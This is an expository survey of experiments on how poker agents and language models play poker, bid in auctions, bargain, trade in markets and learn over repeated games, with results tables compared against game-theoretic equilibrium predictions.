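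In no-limit hold'em, players choose how much to bet, and the game is too large for anyone to calculate an agent's exploitability exactly, so the evidence comes from matches. Libratus beat leading professionals at the two-player game in 2017, and Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. A more recent agent, GTO Wizard AI, beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker competition, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. Provost and colleagues, whose company makes GTO Wizard AI, give about 5 big blinds per 100 hands as a typical win rate for a strong professional. Slumbot's exploitability must be at least about 19 big blinds per 100 hands, since an opponent that exploited it perfectly would win at least as much as GTO Wizard AI did.

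GTO Wizard AI also learned by reinforcement learning, over hundreds of millions of hands against itself, but it plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adjust to its opponents.

The guarantee behind these methods covers only two-player zero-sum games, where an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. This may not hold with three players. In a three-player version of Kuhn poker with four cards, the second player can shift winnings from one opponent to the other without leaving equilibrium or changing its own result. The opponent who loses out has made no mistake and can't prevent it. Pluribus won at six-player tables without any such guarantee, so its success is evidence of how well it plays against those opponents rather than evidence about equilibrium play in general.

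### Leaving equilibrium on purpose

An equilibrium strategy can also miss easy profits. One of the practice opponents in *AlphaExploitem* is a "nit" that bets and calls only with a king. If the nit plays second in Kuhn poker, the first player's equilibrium strategy still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand, as it would against a perfect opponent, because the nit errs only in how often it bluffs and calls. A first player who knew how the nit plays could bluff with every jack, fold every queen to a bet, and win 1/6 of a chip per hand.

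The risk is that the player has misjudged its opponent. If the first player also bets every king, an opponent that understands this new strategy can call with every queen and bluff with every jack after a check. The first player then loses half a chip per hand, nine times its equilibrium loss.

Murgoci and colleagues trained an agent to recognise such opportunities. It practised against past versions of itself and weak, hand-made opponents, and it could see a record of earlier hands against the current opponent. They tested it on Kuhn poker and on Leduc hold'em, which has six cards, two betting rounds and one shared card. The table gives its average winnings in big blinds per hand.

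| Game and opponents | With the record of earlier hands | With the record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The agent's weights were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from what it inferred from earlier hands. Neither equilibrium nor pure reinforcement predicts well how it will treat a nit (a player who plays only strong hands) after 50 hands, because the agent responds to what its opponent did as well as to its own results. Belief-based learning describes the agent better, though nobody programmed it to make explicit forecasts.

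Almost all the opponents in these tests kept to one strategy throughout. An opponent that pretended to be overly cautious for 50 hands and then started calling could be much more dangerous. The agent lost slightly to an equilibrium player.

*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) shows more clearly how much trying to exploit opponents can reduce an agent's winnings. Its agent learned to stay closer to equilibrium against opponents with fewer weaknesses. In Leduc, it earned an average of 0.106 big blinds per hand more than an equilibrium player across 12 opponents, and 0.821 more against the most reckless one. But it did worse than the equilibrium player against four of the milder opponents, by as much as 0.171, and 0.050 worse against an equilibrium opponent. An agent like this will probably earn more than an equilibrium player against a field of weak players, but not against good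 ones.

### Language models against equilibrium players

Language models are usually trained on a lot of writing about poker, including explanations of equilibrium strategy. Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, tested whether eight models, up to OpenAI's o4-mini, could use that knowledge. In Leduc, every model lost to an agent trained with CFR+, and in limit hold'em, every model lost to one trained with a neural-network version of CFR. Some did better against agents trained by other methods. In Leduc, GPT-4.1-mini won 41.5 chips from an agent trained by a neural form of fictitious play and 60.5 from a deep Q-learning agent.

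Each pairing played only 100 games, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. GPT-4o and o4-mini each lost 8 chips to the CFR+ agent in Leduc, where a player can lose up to 14 in a single game. In limit hold'em, o4-mini won 111 chips from the deep Q-learning agent and lost 105 to the fictitious-play agent, but a player can win or lose 99 in one game. The consistent losses to the CFR agents are stronger evidence than any single score.

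The models' written reasoning suggests why they lost. GPT-4o's reasoning favored folding a king and a ten as a weak hand, although an equity calculator estimated about a 60% chance of winning. A small Qwen model's reasoning correctly favored folding, but the model then raised, so an analyst reading only the explanation would have predicted the wrong move.

In early 2026, Provost and colleagues ran a larger test in which 14 language models each played 5,000 hands of no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI. They used a statistical method that removes much of the luck from the results, so they needed only about a tenth as many hands. GPT-5.3 did best but still lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-4, released about three years earlier, lost 136, roughly twice what a player would lose by always folding.

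Some of these losses came from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits. Others came from strategy. When the opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its best hands, so an observant opponent could fold almost any weaker hand. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt, so it never took advantage of this pattern. The researchers think the models are probably highly exploitable, but their benchmark measures only the losses that occur even against an equilibrium player.

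Language models have improved since then, and detailed instructions help a great deal. Li, Wang and Huang (2026), in *PokerSkill*, built a program that reads the cards and betting history, picks out the relevant advice from a library written by experienced players, and narrows the choice to a few sensible actions. The model then chooses one. These are the results against GTO Wizard AI, in big blinds per 100 hands:

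| Model | Plain prompt | With expert guidance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |

With this help, all three models lost less than Slumbot had. None needed poker training, whereas Libratus took over 15 million core-hours of computing. But the library includes tables that give the equilibrium frequencies for raising, calling or folding each starting hand, so part of the improvement comes from equilibrium strategy that people worked out and supplied. Knowing the instructions given to one of these agents is at least as important for predicting how it will play as knowing which model it uses.

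### Language models against each other

Most agents will play against other imperfect agents rather than an equilibrium player. Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle, has language models play no-limit hold'em against each other. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first large tournament, in which ten models played about 180,000 hands each. To reduce the effect of luck, they played each set of 100 hands twice, with the seats and cards swapped the second time. The models were prompted to play an equilibrium strategy by default and to deviate only to exploit an opponent. They could see all earlier play in the set, including the opponent's hidden cards from each finished hand.

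GPT-5.2 won the most, at 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5 mini lost 94.9. A perfect opponent would have won at least as much as GPT-5.2 did, so the other nine models could be exploited for an average of at least about 47 big blinds per 100 hands. This is much stronger evidence that language models are exploitable than their lack of bluffs against GTO Wizard AI. It also shows that models don't necessarily play an equilibrium strategy when told to.

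Three models took part in both this tournament and the GTO Wizard test:

| Model | Against GTO Wizard AI | Against other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | +17.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | −15.2 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | +27.1 |

Grok 4 lost the most to the near-equilibrium agent, GTO Wizard AI, but won the most from other models. The exact figures aren't comparable, because the two tests used different prompts and stack sizes and Grok 4's result against GTO Wizard AI is uncertain by about 15 either way. The reversal is still plausible, because Grok 4 had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents but won heavily in its best matchups, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. A firm that chose a bargaining agent from a league table like this could easily end up with one that beats weak opponents and loses badly to a strong one.

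*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives newer ratings for 28 models, with poker results up to October 2026. GPT-6 Astra leads with a rating of 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 417 and GPT-5.5 at 412. The margins of error overlap, and a 22-point lead means winning only about 53% of matches. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the top three across all of Game Arena's games, have no poker rating yet. The ratings compare language models only with each other, so they don't show how far GPT-6 Astra is from equilibrium. However, GPT-5.5 with a plain prompt lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands to GTO Wizard AI, and GPT-6 Astra is rated only slightly higher, which gives some reason to doubt that it has reached equilibrium.

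These totals also don't show whether a model played differently on the hundredth hand than on the first. To separate a model's starting strategy from its adaptation, an analyst could return to Kuhn poker, which has only 12 decisions. The analyst would give the model each decision a few hundred times with no history, record how often it bets or calls, and calculate its exploitability exactly. Repeating the test with a record of 50 hands against an opponent who folds too often would show whether the model bluffs more when bluffing is more profitable. Changing the bet size and solving the new game first would be wise, because the model may have memorised the published solution.

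## Testing language models in auctions and bargaining

A language model that enters an auction for the first time has no past payoffs to learn from, so a pure reinforcement model makes no useful prediction about its first bid. Equilibrium predicts an exact amount. GPT-5-mini bids very close to that amount when given its own value for the item, but does much worse when given only a rough estimate of that value. In bargaining, language models usually reach a deal, but they take longer than equilibrium predicts and split the gains differently. The models tested all date from March 2026 or earlier, and developers have released stronger ones since.

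### A single bid

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; results updated September 2026) tested five models in seven kinds of auction. In each auction, three copies of the same model bid against one another. The prompt gave each copy the rules, its own information and an instruction to maximise its expected profit. The copies had no record of earlier auctions.

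In the two simplest auctions, private values were uniformly distributed from 0 to 49. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of the bidder's value under first-price rules and the full value under second-price rules. Each model's score is the average distance of its bids from equilibrium, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid. In the first-price auction, the average equilibrium bid is about 16.3, so a score of 10% means bids were about 1.63 away from equilibrium on average.

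Three other auctions used linked values, which had a shared part and a private part, so a bidder with a high value could expect its rivals to have high values too. Two of these were clock auctions, in which the price rises step by step and each bidder decides whether to stay in. Bidders see when others drop out in the open version but not in the closed one. In the last two auctions, the item had a common value, the same for everyone, and each bidder saw only a rough estimate of it.

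| Auction | People | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 24.1% | 38.2% |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6% | 0.2% | 8.7% | 3.0% | 9.7% | 54.9% |
| Second-price, linked values | 9.3% | 1.4% | 10.7% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 53.1% |
| Open clock, linked values | 3.5% | no bids | 0.8% | too few bids | 5.7% | too few bids |
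| Closed clock, linked values | 5.8% | no bids | 0.5% | 1.3% | too few bids | too few bids |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 30.2% | 60.0% | 59.5% | 54.1% | 53.7% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 14.8% | 40.6% | 30.9% | 27.2% | 32.3% |

GPT-5-mini is the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering. In first-price auctions with private values, all of its bids were within 2% of equilibrium.

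GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too much in the first-price auction. A bidder that always bid 85% of its value would score about 27.5%, much like GPT-4o. Overbidding by rivals would not justify this strategy, because bidding two-thirds of its value is still the best response to rivals who bid 85% of theirs. Against such rivals, a bidder with a value of 30 cuts its expected profit by 27% if it bids 25.5 instead of 20.

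In the second-price auction, GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid below their values, while about two-thirds of Claude's errors were overbids. In a separate run, GPT-4o's bids averaged about 12% below value. A habit of bidding 10% to 15% below value, whatever the payment rule, could explain most of GPT-4o's errors in both auctions. Risk aversion is a less convincing explanation, because it would raise first-price bids but gives no reason to bid below value when the winner pays someone else's bid. The habit also loses much less profit in the second-price auction, where bidding 12% too low reduces expected profit by only about 4% at a value of 30.

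Small differences between these scores mean little. When Shah and colleagues changed GPT-4o's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, its second-price score ranged from 8.7% to 14.8%.

### Which auctions are harder

People and the three middling models had difficulty with much the same auctions. All of them bid further from equilibrium in first-price than in second-price auctions, and closer to it in clock auctions than in sealed ones wherever there were enough bids to judge. If we rank the five auctions without common values by difficulty, the rankings for GPT-4o and people agree on eight of the ten pairs. Llama-3-8B's ranking of the sealed auctions was the reverse of the human one, and GPT-5-mini made too few errors for us to rank the auctions.

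The sizes of the errors are much harder to compare. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human scores from published averages, and the first-price score comes from auctions with five bidders. Bidding one's full value scores 25% with five bidders but 50% with three. The reconstructed human score of 24.8% means that people bid almost their full value, so GPT-4o's similar score reflects quite different behaviour.

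Equilibrium gives no reason for a clock auction to be easier than a sealed second-price auction, since a bidder should stay in until the price reaches its value, which amounts to bidding that value. Yet even describing a sealed second-price auction as a clock cut GPT-4o's average error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, while raising Gemini's from 5.0% to 9.3%. These models, like the people who bargained differently when experimenters reworded the instructions, are sensitive to wording, so a forecast for one of them needs the exact wording of its prompt.

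GPT-5-mini stated the right strategy for the clock auctions but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids. A firm that only asked the model how to bid would have missed this failure.

Shah and colleagues also simulated an eBay-style auction with private values. The winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 63% of auctions with a fixed closing time, but in only 7% of auctions where a late winning bid would extend the bidding. Field studies of people bidding on eBay and Amazon found the same contrast.

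### When the item's value is uncertain

All five models, like people, were further from equilibrium in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions. Even GPT-5-mini had errors of 30.2% in the first-price auctions and 14.8% in the second-price ones. A bidder in a common-value auction has to allow for the winner's curse, while a bidder with a private value needs only that value and a simple bidding rule.

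These percentages are less reliable than the others. Shah and colleagues give an equilibrium formula for first-price auctions that applies when the range of possible values is much wider than the range of errors in the estimates. In their auctions, the item was worth between 20 and 29, but an estimate could be off by up to 20 in either direction.

Winners' profits, which don't depend on that formula, also show a winner's curse. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o winners lost an average of 2.54 with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. In second-price auctions, they gained an average of 1.30 with four bidders but lost 2.83 with seven. A bidder that ignored its estimate and always bid 19 could never have lost money. Equilibrium bidders wouldn't lose on average either, since any bidder that did could do better by staying out.

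The growing losses suggest that GPT-4o didn't allow enough for the number of rivals. Cursed equilibrium describes this kind of mistake better than ordinary equilibrium. A Q-learner could eventually correct the mistake by recording its losses, but a model that bids once has no losses to learn from.

### Bargaining with a better-informed buyer

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between language models and compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. A seller makes goods for $30 each, and a buyer can resell them for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. The buyer and seller take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment, for up to ten rounds. Their combined profit is highest when the order equals average demand, at about $2,160 if demand is high and $960 if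 it is low.

The prompts also gave each side a discount factor, from 0.4 for the least patient to 0.9 for the most.

In equilibrium, a buyer who moves first proposes a quantity that reveals whether its demand is high or low, and the seller accepts. If the seller moves first, a high-demand buyer accepts at once, while a low-demand buyer makes a counteroffer that the seller accepts in round two. The table compares this prediction with 2,160 negotiations in which each of nine models bargained with a copy of itself. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Flash, Qwen3-Max, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-14B.

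| Outcome | Equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations that end in a deal | 100% | 98.9% |
| Share of possible profit created | 100% | 95.4% |
| Rounds needed | 1.25 | 2.98 |
| Share of possible profit after discounting for delay | 96.4% | 66.2% |
| Buyer's share, buyer much more patient | 91% | 70.9% |
| Buyer's share, seller much more patient | 13% | 40.2% |

Equilibrium correctly predicts that nearly all negotiations end in a deal, that the deals create most of the possible profit, and that the more patient side gets more of it. But it overstates the effect of patience, because every model agreed to splits closer to even. It predicts that an impatient buyer gets 13% of the profit, whereas models in that role got about 40%.

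Opening offers help explain the extra rounds. Buyers who moved first asked for an average of 77.8 units when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low, very close to the equilibrium quantities. Sellers who moved first offered an average of 60.5 units, roughly midway between the two. An order of 60 creates only 83% of the possible profit with high demand and 62% with low demand. The sellers offered terms suited to average demand, which no buyer had, rather than terms that one type of buyer would accept and the other refuse. The two sides then needed more rounds to find a better quantity.

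Whether these extra rounds matter depends on the operator. Language models exchange offers in seconds, so the real loss from delay may be close to zero. The drop to 66.2% comes from the discount factors in the prompt.

Equilibrium predicts no differences between providers, because nothing in the game depends on who built the model. But when copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got 38% to 42% of the profit with OpenAI's models, 44% to 54% with Google's and 53% to 91% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The 91% came from Qwen3-Max, which got only 61% when it bought from Gemini-3-Pro and an average of only 27% when it sold to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro. Its high buyer share against itself therefore reflects how readily it concedes as a seller at least as much as how well it bargains as a buyer.

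A stronger model did help when both models came from the same provider. The weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2% of the profit when it bought from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 got 52.3% as the buyer when they swapped roles.

Liang and Xu report that patience, buyer type, who moved first and model tier together explained only about 15% of the variation in buyers' shares. Patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation. Knowing both sides' discount factors would improve a forecast of the average split, but would leave the result of a single negotiation very uncertain.

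Weaker models also accepted contracts that lost money, although the prompt told them not to. One side made a loss in 36.2% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations and 20.0% of Qwen2.5-14B's, but in almost none of those between the stronger models. The buyer usually took the loss, probably because it had to estimate its revenue from uncertain demand, while the seller only had to add up its costs. Most deviations from equilibrium reduce a player's profit without making it negative, so these losses are a more basic failure. A profit check before signing would prevent most of them.

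### When both sides have a private limit

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 15,000 negotiations over consumer goods. Each model played both buyer and seller, against the other models and against itself. The buyer didn't know the seller's cost, and the seller didn't know the most the buyer would pay. The seller posted a price, then the two could exchange offers and messages for up to ten rounds. The prompts included advice on tactics, such as making an ambitious first offer and conceding gradually.

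The table covers items on which a worthwhile deal was possible. The shares are averages over the deals that the two sides reached.

| Model | Share of gains as buyer | Deals closed as buyer | Share of gains as seller | Deals closed as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
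| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its cost, compared with about twice for the other models, and then made large concessions. As a buyer, it conceded the least. Gemini-2.5-Flash made the largest concessions as a buyer and still closed the fewest deals, so conceding more didn't make agreement more likely.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem suggests that these models closed too many deals to be playing an equilibrium, although Bergemann and colleagues didn't calculate one. For a second-hand item listed at $200, the researchers' formulas make the seller's cost equally likely to be anything from $60 to $90 and the buyer's limit anything from $40 to $210. Applying the theorem's method to these ranges shows that even the best equilibrium closes only about 89% of the worthwhile deals, losing those where the buyer's limit is less than about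 $14 above the seller's cost. Most of the models closed well over 90%.

This comparison is rough, since some items had different price ranges and the models saw past prices rather than the ranges. But it suggests that at least one side often conceded when an equilibrium player would have held out. The models' owners may not mind, because a player can't gain by holding out without losing some deals that would have benefited both sides.

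In some negotiations, no worthwhile deal existed and the right outcome was to walk away. With o3 as the buyer, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash in 9.5%. When o3 faced a copy of itself, the seller never sold at a loss. A model's record against gentle opponents may therefore understate how often it could lose money against a tougher one.

### Training a model to bargain

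Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The models first learned to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then learned by reinforcement while bargaining against GPT-4.1. In this second stage, the model played eight negotiations for each item and pair of limits, and training made it more likely to repeat its choices from the negotiations that earned higher rewards.

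The results below are all from tests against GPT-4.1. The last column covers cases in which no worthwhile deal existed.

| Stage | Qwen3-8B's share of gains as buyer | Worthwhile deals closed by Qwen3-14B as seller | Loss-making deals by Qwen3-8B as seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.4% | 97.3% | 4.0% |
| After imitation | 40.8% | 49.3% | 0.5% |
| After reinforcement learning | 20.4% | 99.0% | 4.0% |

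Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. In most cases, they roughly doubled their share of the gains. Qwen3-8B also made fewer sales at a loss, but Qwen3-14B now lost half of its worthwhile deals as a seller. Reinforcement learning largely reversed these changes.

The reward for each negotiation was

R = 0.5 × P + 0.5 × E + 0.5 × C + S

P is the fraction of the model's messages that contained a valid command, E is the fraction of those commands that ran correctly, and C measures whether its offers and acceptances were consistent. S is the model's share of the gains from a deal, or zero if it made no deal or a loss-making one. The model therefore earned the same for refusing a bad deal as for accepting one, and it always earned something for a worthwhile deal, however poor the price.

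This explains the change in Qwen3-14B as a seller well, because closing more deals on worse terms was the better policy under this reward. After reinforcement learning, it closed 99.0% of worthwhile deals at an average share of 40.2%, so its average S was about 0.40. After imitation, it closed only 49.3%, so its average S would have been 0.34 even with a 68% share, the highest seller's share that Bergemann and colleagues report for that stage in any price group.

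The same explanation fails for Qwen3-8B as a buyer. After imitation, it closed about 70% of worthwhile deals at a share of 40.8%, for an average S of about 0.28. After reinforcement learning, its share was 20.4%, so even closing every deal would have given it an average S of only 0.20. Because the same model trained in both roles, it may have learned to concede as a seller and carried that habit over to buying. The rewards for valid commands and consistent offers may also have favoured simpler negotiations.

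Bergemann and colleagues propose an explicit penalty for loss-making deals, which would at least teach the model to tell a bad deal from a sensible refusal. The penalty wouldn't necessarily bring the model closer to equilibrium, because training against a single fixed opponent rewards whatever works against that opponent. To predict how such an agent will bargain, an analyst needs to know that it learned by reinforcement, what it was rewarded for, and which opponent it trained against.

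### A market with 22 traders

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a double auction in which traders could keep improving their offers. Each trader knew only its own price limit, and the limits ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 on both sides. The benchmark is the competitive equilibrium price of $2.00, at which buyers want to buy as much as sellers want to sell. In a 1962 experiment, the economist Vernon Smith found that people in a similar market soon traded close to the competitive price, even though none of them knew it.

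Struski and colleagues ran the market ten times with each of three models. In the table, price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Price spread, round 1 | Price spread, round 5 | Share of possible gains, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 15.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 27.6% | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 28.1% | 72% |
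| People, 1962 | 11.8% | 3.5% | not reported |

The smallest model came closest to equilibrium. GPT-5.4 traders usually improved the best offer by one cent and waited for the other side to close the gap, so they made only two to four trades per round on average. Five well-matched trades capture all the gains, because the sixth equilibrium trade is between a buyer and a seller who both have a limit of $2.00 and so adds no gain.

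Each round was capped at 300 turns, which left too little time for such patient bargaining. With 22 traders, each had about 14 turns at first, and closing a $1.00 gap one cent at a time takes about 100 improvements. A longer round might have produced more trades, but traders who considered the time limit would have accepted smaller profits sooner. Most traders earned nothing when everyone used this strategy, though it was reasonable for a single trader.

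### Advice from someone who knows more

In other games, the informed player can only send messages. Suppose an adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and a client has to guess it. The client wants to be exactly right, but the adviser wants the guess to be 0.12 too high. If the client believed exact reports, the adviser would exaggerate. In the most informative equilibrium, the adviser says only whether the number is below or above 0.26, and the client guesses 0.13 or 0.63. When the number is exactly 0.26, the adviser wants a guess of 0.38, which is midway between those two, so either message suits it equally well.

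*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses this game, which economists call cheap talk, as a benchmark for language models that give advice. As the conflict of interest shrinks, the equilibrium message becomes more precise. With a bias of 0.04, the adviser can credibly distinguish four ranges instead of two. A model that reported the exact number despite its bias would depart from equilibrium and benefit its client, so distance from equilibrium is a poor measure of such an adviser's quality.

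*Information Bargaining* (2025) examines persuasion by an informed sender in 62 settings with clear theoretical predictions. Only two of the five models tested, o3 and DeepSeek R1, gave answers that correlated closely enough with these predictions to pass. Both are reasoning models, as is GPT-5-mini.

### Recalling a formula or working it out

A language model may bid near-perfectly in a standard auction only because it has memorized the answer. Many textbooks give the equilibrium formula for first-price auctions with uniform values. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) argues that language models retrieve published solutions to well-known games rather than computing them. If so, they should play those games much as theory prescribes and make their own characteristic errors in unfamiliar ones.

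GPT-5-mini's results fit this argument. It was almost exactly right with private values and much less accurate with common values, where the solution is less familiar. But common-value auctions are also harder to solve, which may explain the errors instead. The bargaining results are similarly ambiguous. The models usually ended up near the most profitable order, which can be found with a standard textbook calculation known as the newsvendor problem. But sellers failed to design an opening offer that would separate the two types of buyer, which takes knowledge of a more specialised model or new reasoning.

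Teo's argument has more difficulty explaining the bids of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The first-price formula was almost certainly in their training data, yet their bids differed by about a quarter from those the formula gives. Evidently, a model won't necessarily use a solution just because it was in the training data.

Altered games provide a more direct test. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) compares textbook games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, with games whose payoffs are newly generated. In one pattern it identifies, accuracy is perfect on the textbook games but falls sharply on the new ones, and worked examples disrupt performance. Players in these simple games choose from a table of payoffs, so the finding is only indirect evidence about auctions.

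The same idea is easy to apply to the three-bidder first-price auction, where each of the following changes moves the equilibrium bid away from two-thirds of the bidder's value.

| Change to the auction | Bidder's value | Equilibrium bid | Bid from the remembered formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values range evenly from 20 to 50 | 35 | 30 | 23.3 |
| Values start at 0, but high values are more common (the earlier w² prior) | 30 | 24 | 20 |
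| Values start at 0, and the winner pays half its bid | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The last change is especially useful because the right bid is higher than the item's value. A model that has learned never to bid above its value will bid too low, while one that calculates the payoffs will account for the fact that a bid of 40 costs only 20. An analyst should run each version many times with different values, and include some ordinary first-price auctions to check that the model still bids sensibly in them. If the model passes, its accuracy in the standard auction is much better evidence of how it will bid under a company's unusual rules.

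## Testing whether language models learn over repeated rounds

A language model with earlier rounds in its prompt could repeat moves that worked, predict its opponent's next move or ignore those rounds. Which it does depends on the model, the game and sometimes a single instruction in the prompt. In the main tests, GPT-5 clearly responded to its opponents' play, while some models that answer without reasoning first hardly reacted to it.

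Most of these tests used games without private information, so they show how well models learn an opponent's habits, but not whether models can infer its type.

### An inspection game

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 2,099 language-model agents and 251 people in two repeated games. In the first, an employee works or shirks while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employee earns 50 for working when inspected or shirking when not inspected, and nothing otherwise. People and agents played the employee for 150 rounds. The employer was a program that tracked how often the employee worked, allowed for the employee's likely reactions and added some randomness. The agents' prompts showed the last ten rounds.

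An employee who tosses a coin earns 25 per round on average, whatever the employer does. To earn more, the employee has to predict the employer, and an employee who becomes predictable can easily earn less.

The researchers compared reinforcement and fictitious play with two other descriptions of each group's choices:

- *Fixed rate:* the player works with a constant probability, whatever has happened. The researchers call this a mixed equilibrium, but they fitted the rate to each player, so it need not be the equilibrium rate.
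- *Influence play:* the player forecasts the employer as in fictitious play, but also considers how its own choices affect what the employer expects.

| Players | Average payoff | Rounds worked | Best-fitting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | about 27 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | 34% | Influence play |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 5% | Reinforcement |
| GPT-4.1, asked for a forecast | 27.8 | 47% | Influence play |
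| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 1% | Reinforcement |
| DeepSeek, asked for a forecast | 25.1 | 40% | Fictitious play |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | – | No learning rule beat a fixed rate |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, asked for a forecast | 22.4 | 23% | Influence play |

DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 may not have been reinforcement learners when nobody asked them for a forecast, even though the table seems to show that they were. The average DeepSeek agent worked in only about two of 150 rounds and almost never changed its choice, so it was easy to predict one round ahead. In whole games generated by the fitted reinforcement rule alone, simulated DeepSeek agents worked in 66% of rounds. Simulated GPT-4.1 agents worked in 59% of rounds, compared with 5% in the real games.

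DeepSeek's shirking succeeded in only about 36% of rounds, so an agent that learned from its payoffs would have had good reason to try working. The simulated learner tried working and earned about 27 per round, compared with DeepSeek's 18. DeepSeek hardly learned, and reinforcement fitted its choices best only because the other rules fitted even worse. The researchers also set the temperature of these models to zero, which probably made their choices more repetitive.

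Influence play described GPT-5 much better. A simulated player using it worked in 32% of rounds, close to GPT-5's 34%, and earned nearly the same payoff, but changed its choice in only 43% of rounds, compared with 53% for GPT-5. For people, the model closely reproduced the work rate, the payoff and how often they changed their choice. But its advantage over a fixed rate was only about twice the margin of error for people, compared with 29 times for GPT-5. The evidence that choices depended on the history was therefore much clearer for GPT-5 than for people.

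### What asking for a forecast changes

In the forecast condition, the agent had to predict the employer's next choice in every round. All three models that played with and without this instruction earned much more with it, but mostly not because they predicted well. An agent that best-responds to its forecast in this game earns 50 when the forecast is right and nothing when it is wrong, so with 50% accuracy it would average 25. DeepSeek averaged 25.1, and its forecasts were no better than chance. Gemini's forecasts were worse than chance, and only GPT-4.1's were better than chance.

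DeepSeek and Gemini gained mainly because they stopped playing so predictably. Tossing a coin would have served DeepSeek equally well and Gemini better.

The forecasts also changed which learning rule fitted best. This is not very surprising, because belief-based learning assumes that agents forecast and then respond. Sohail and colleagues describe the procedure in one place as the agent making a forecast and then choosing, and in another as the forecast being used to select the matching choice. If the second description is accurate, every choice was a best response to the forecast by design, and only the forecasts are evidence about the model.

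Nyarko and Schotter found little sign that asking people for forecasts changed how they played. Asking a language model for a forecast can change its play completely, so an analyst can't assume that the agent would have played the same way unasked. It is safer to ask a separate copy with the same history. But an operator who wants an agent to pay attention to its opponent may need only one extra instruction.

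### Rock-paper-scissors

In the second game, agents and people played 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs. The simplest program followed its own past frequencies, the second tried to beat a player like the first, and the third tried to beat a player like the second. Each agent faced only one program, and the researchers combined three agents into one artificial participant for the model fitting.

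GPT-5 scored above the human average against all three programs. As the programs became more sophisticated, GPT-5's scores rose, people's fell slightly, and DeepSeek's fell a lot. GPT-5's choices best fitted a rule in which the player considers several levels of reasoning about the opponent. People's choices fitted a rule in which the player gradually infers how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking.

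Without the forecast instruction, that second rule also described DeepSeek best, although reinforcement had described it best in the inspection game. A learning rule estimated in one game is therefore a poor basis for predicting how the same language model will play another. With the instruction, fictitious play, a simpler rule, described DeepSeek best. DeepSeek's overall score hardly changed, but it did less badly against the more sophisticated programs.

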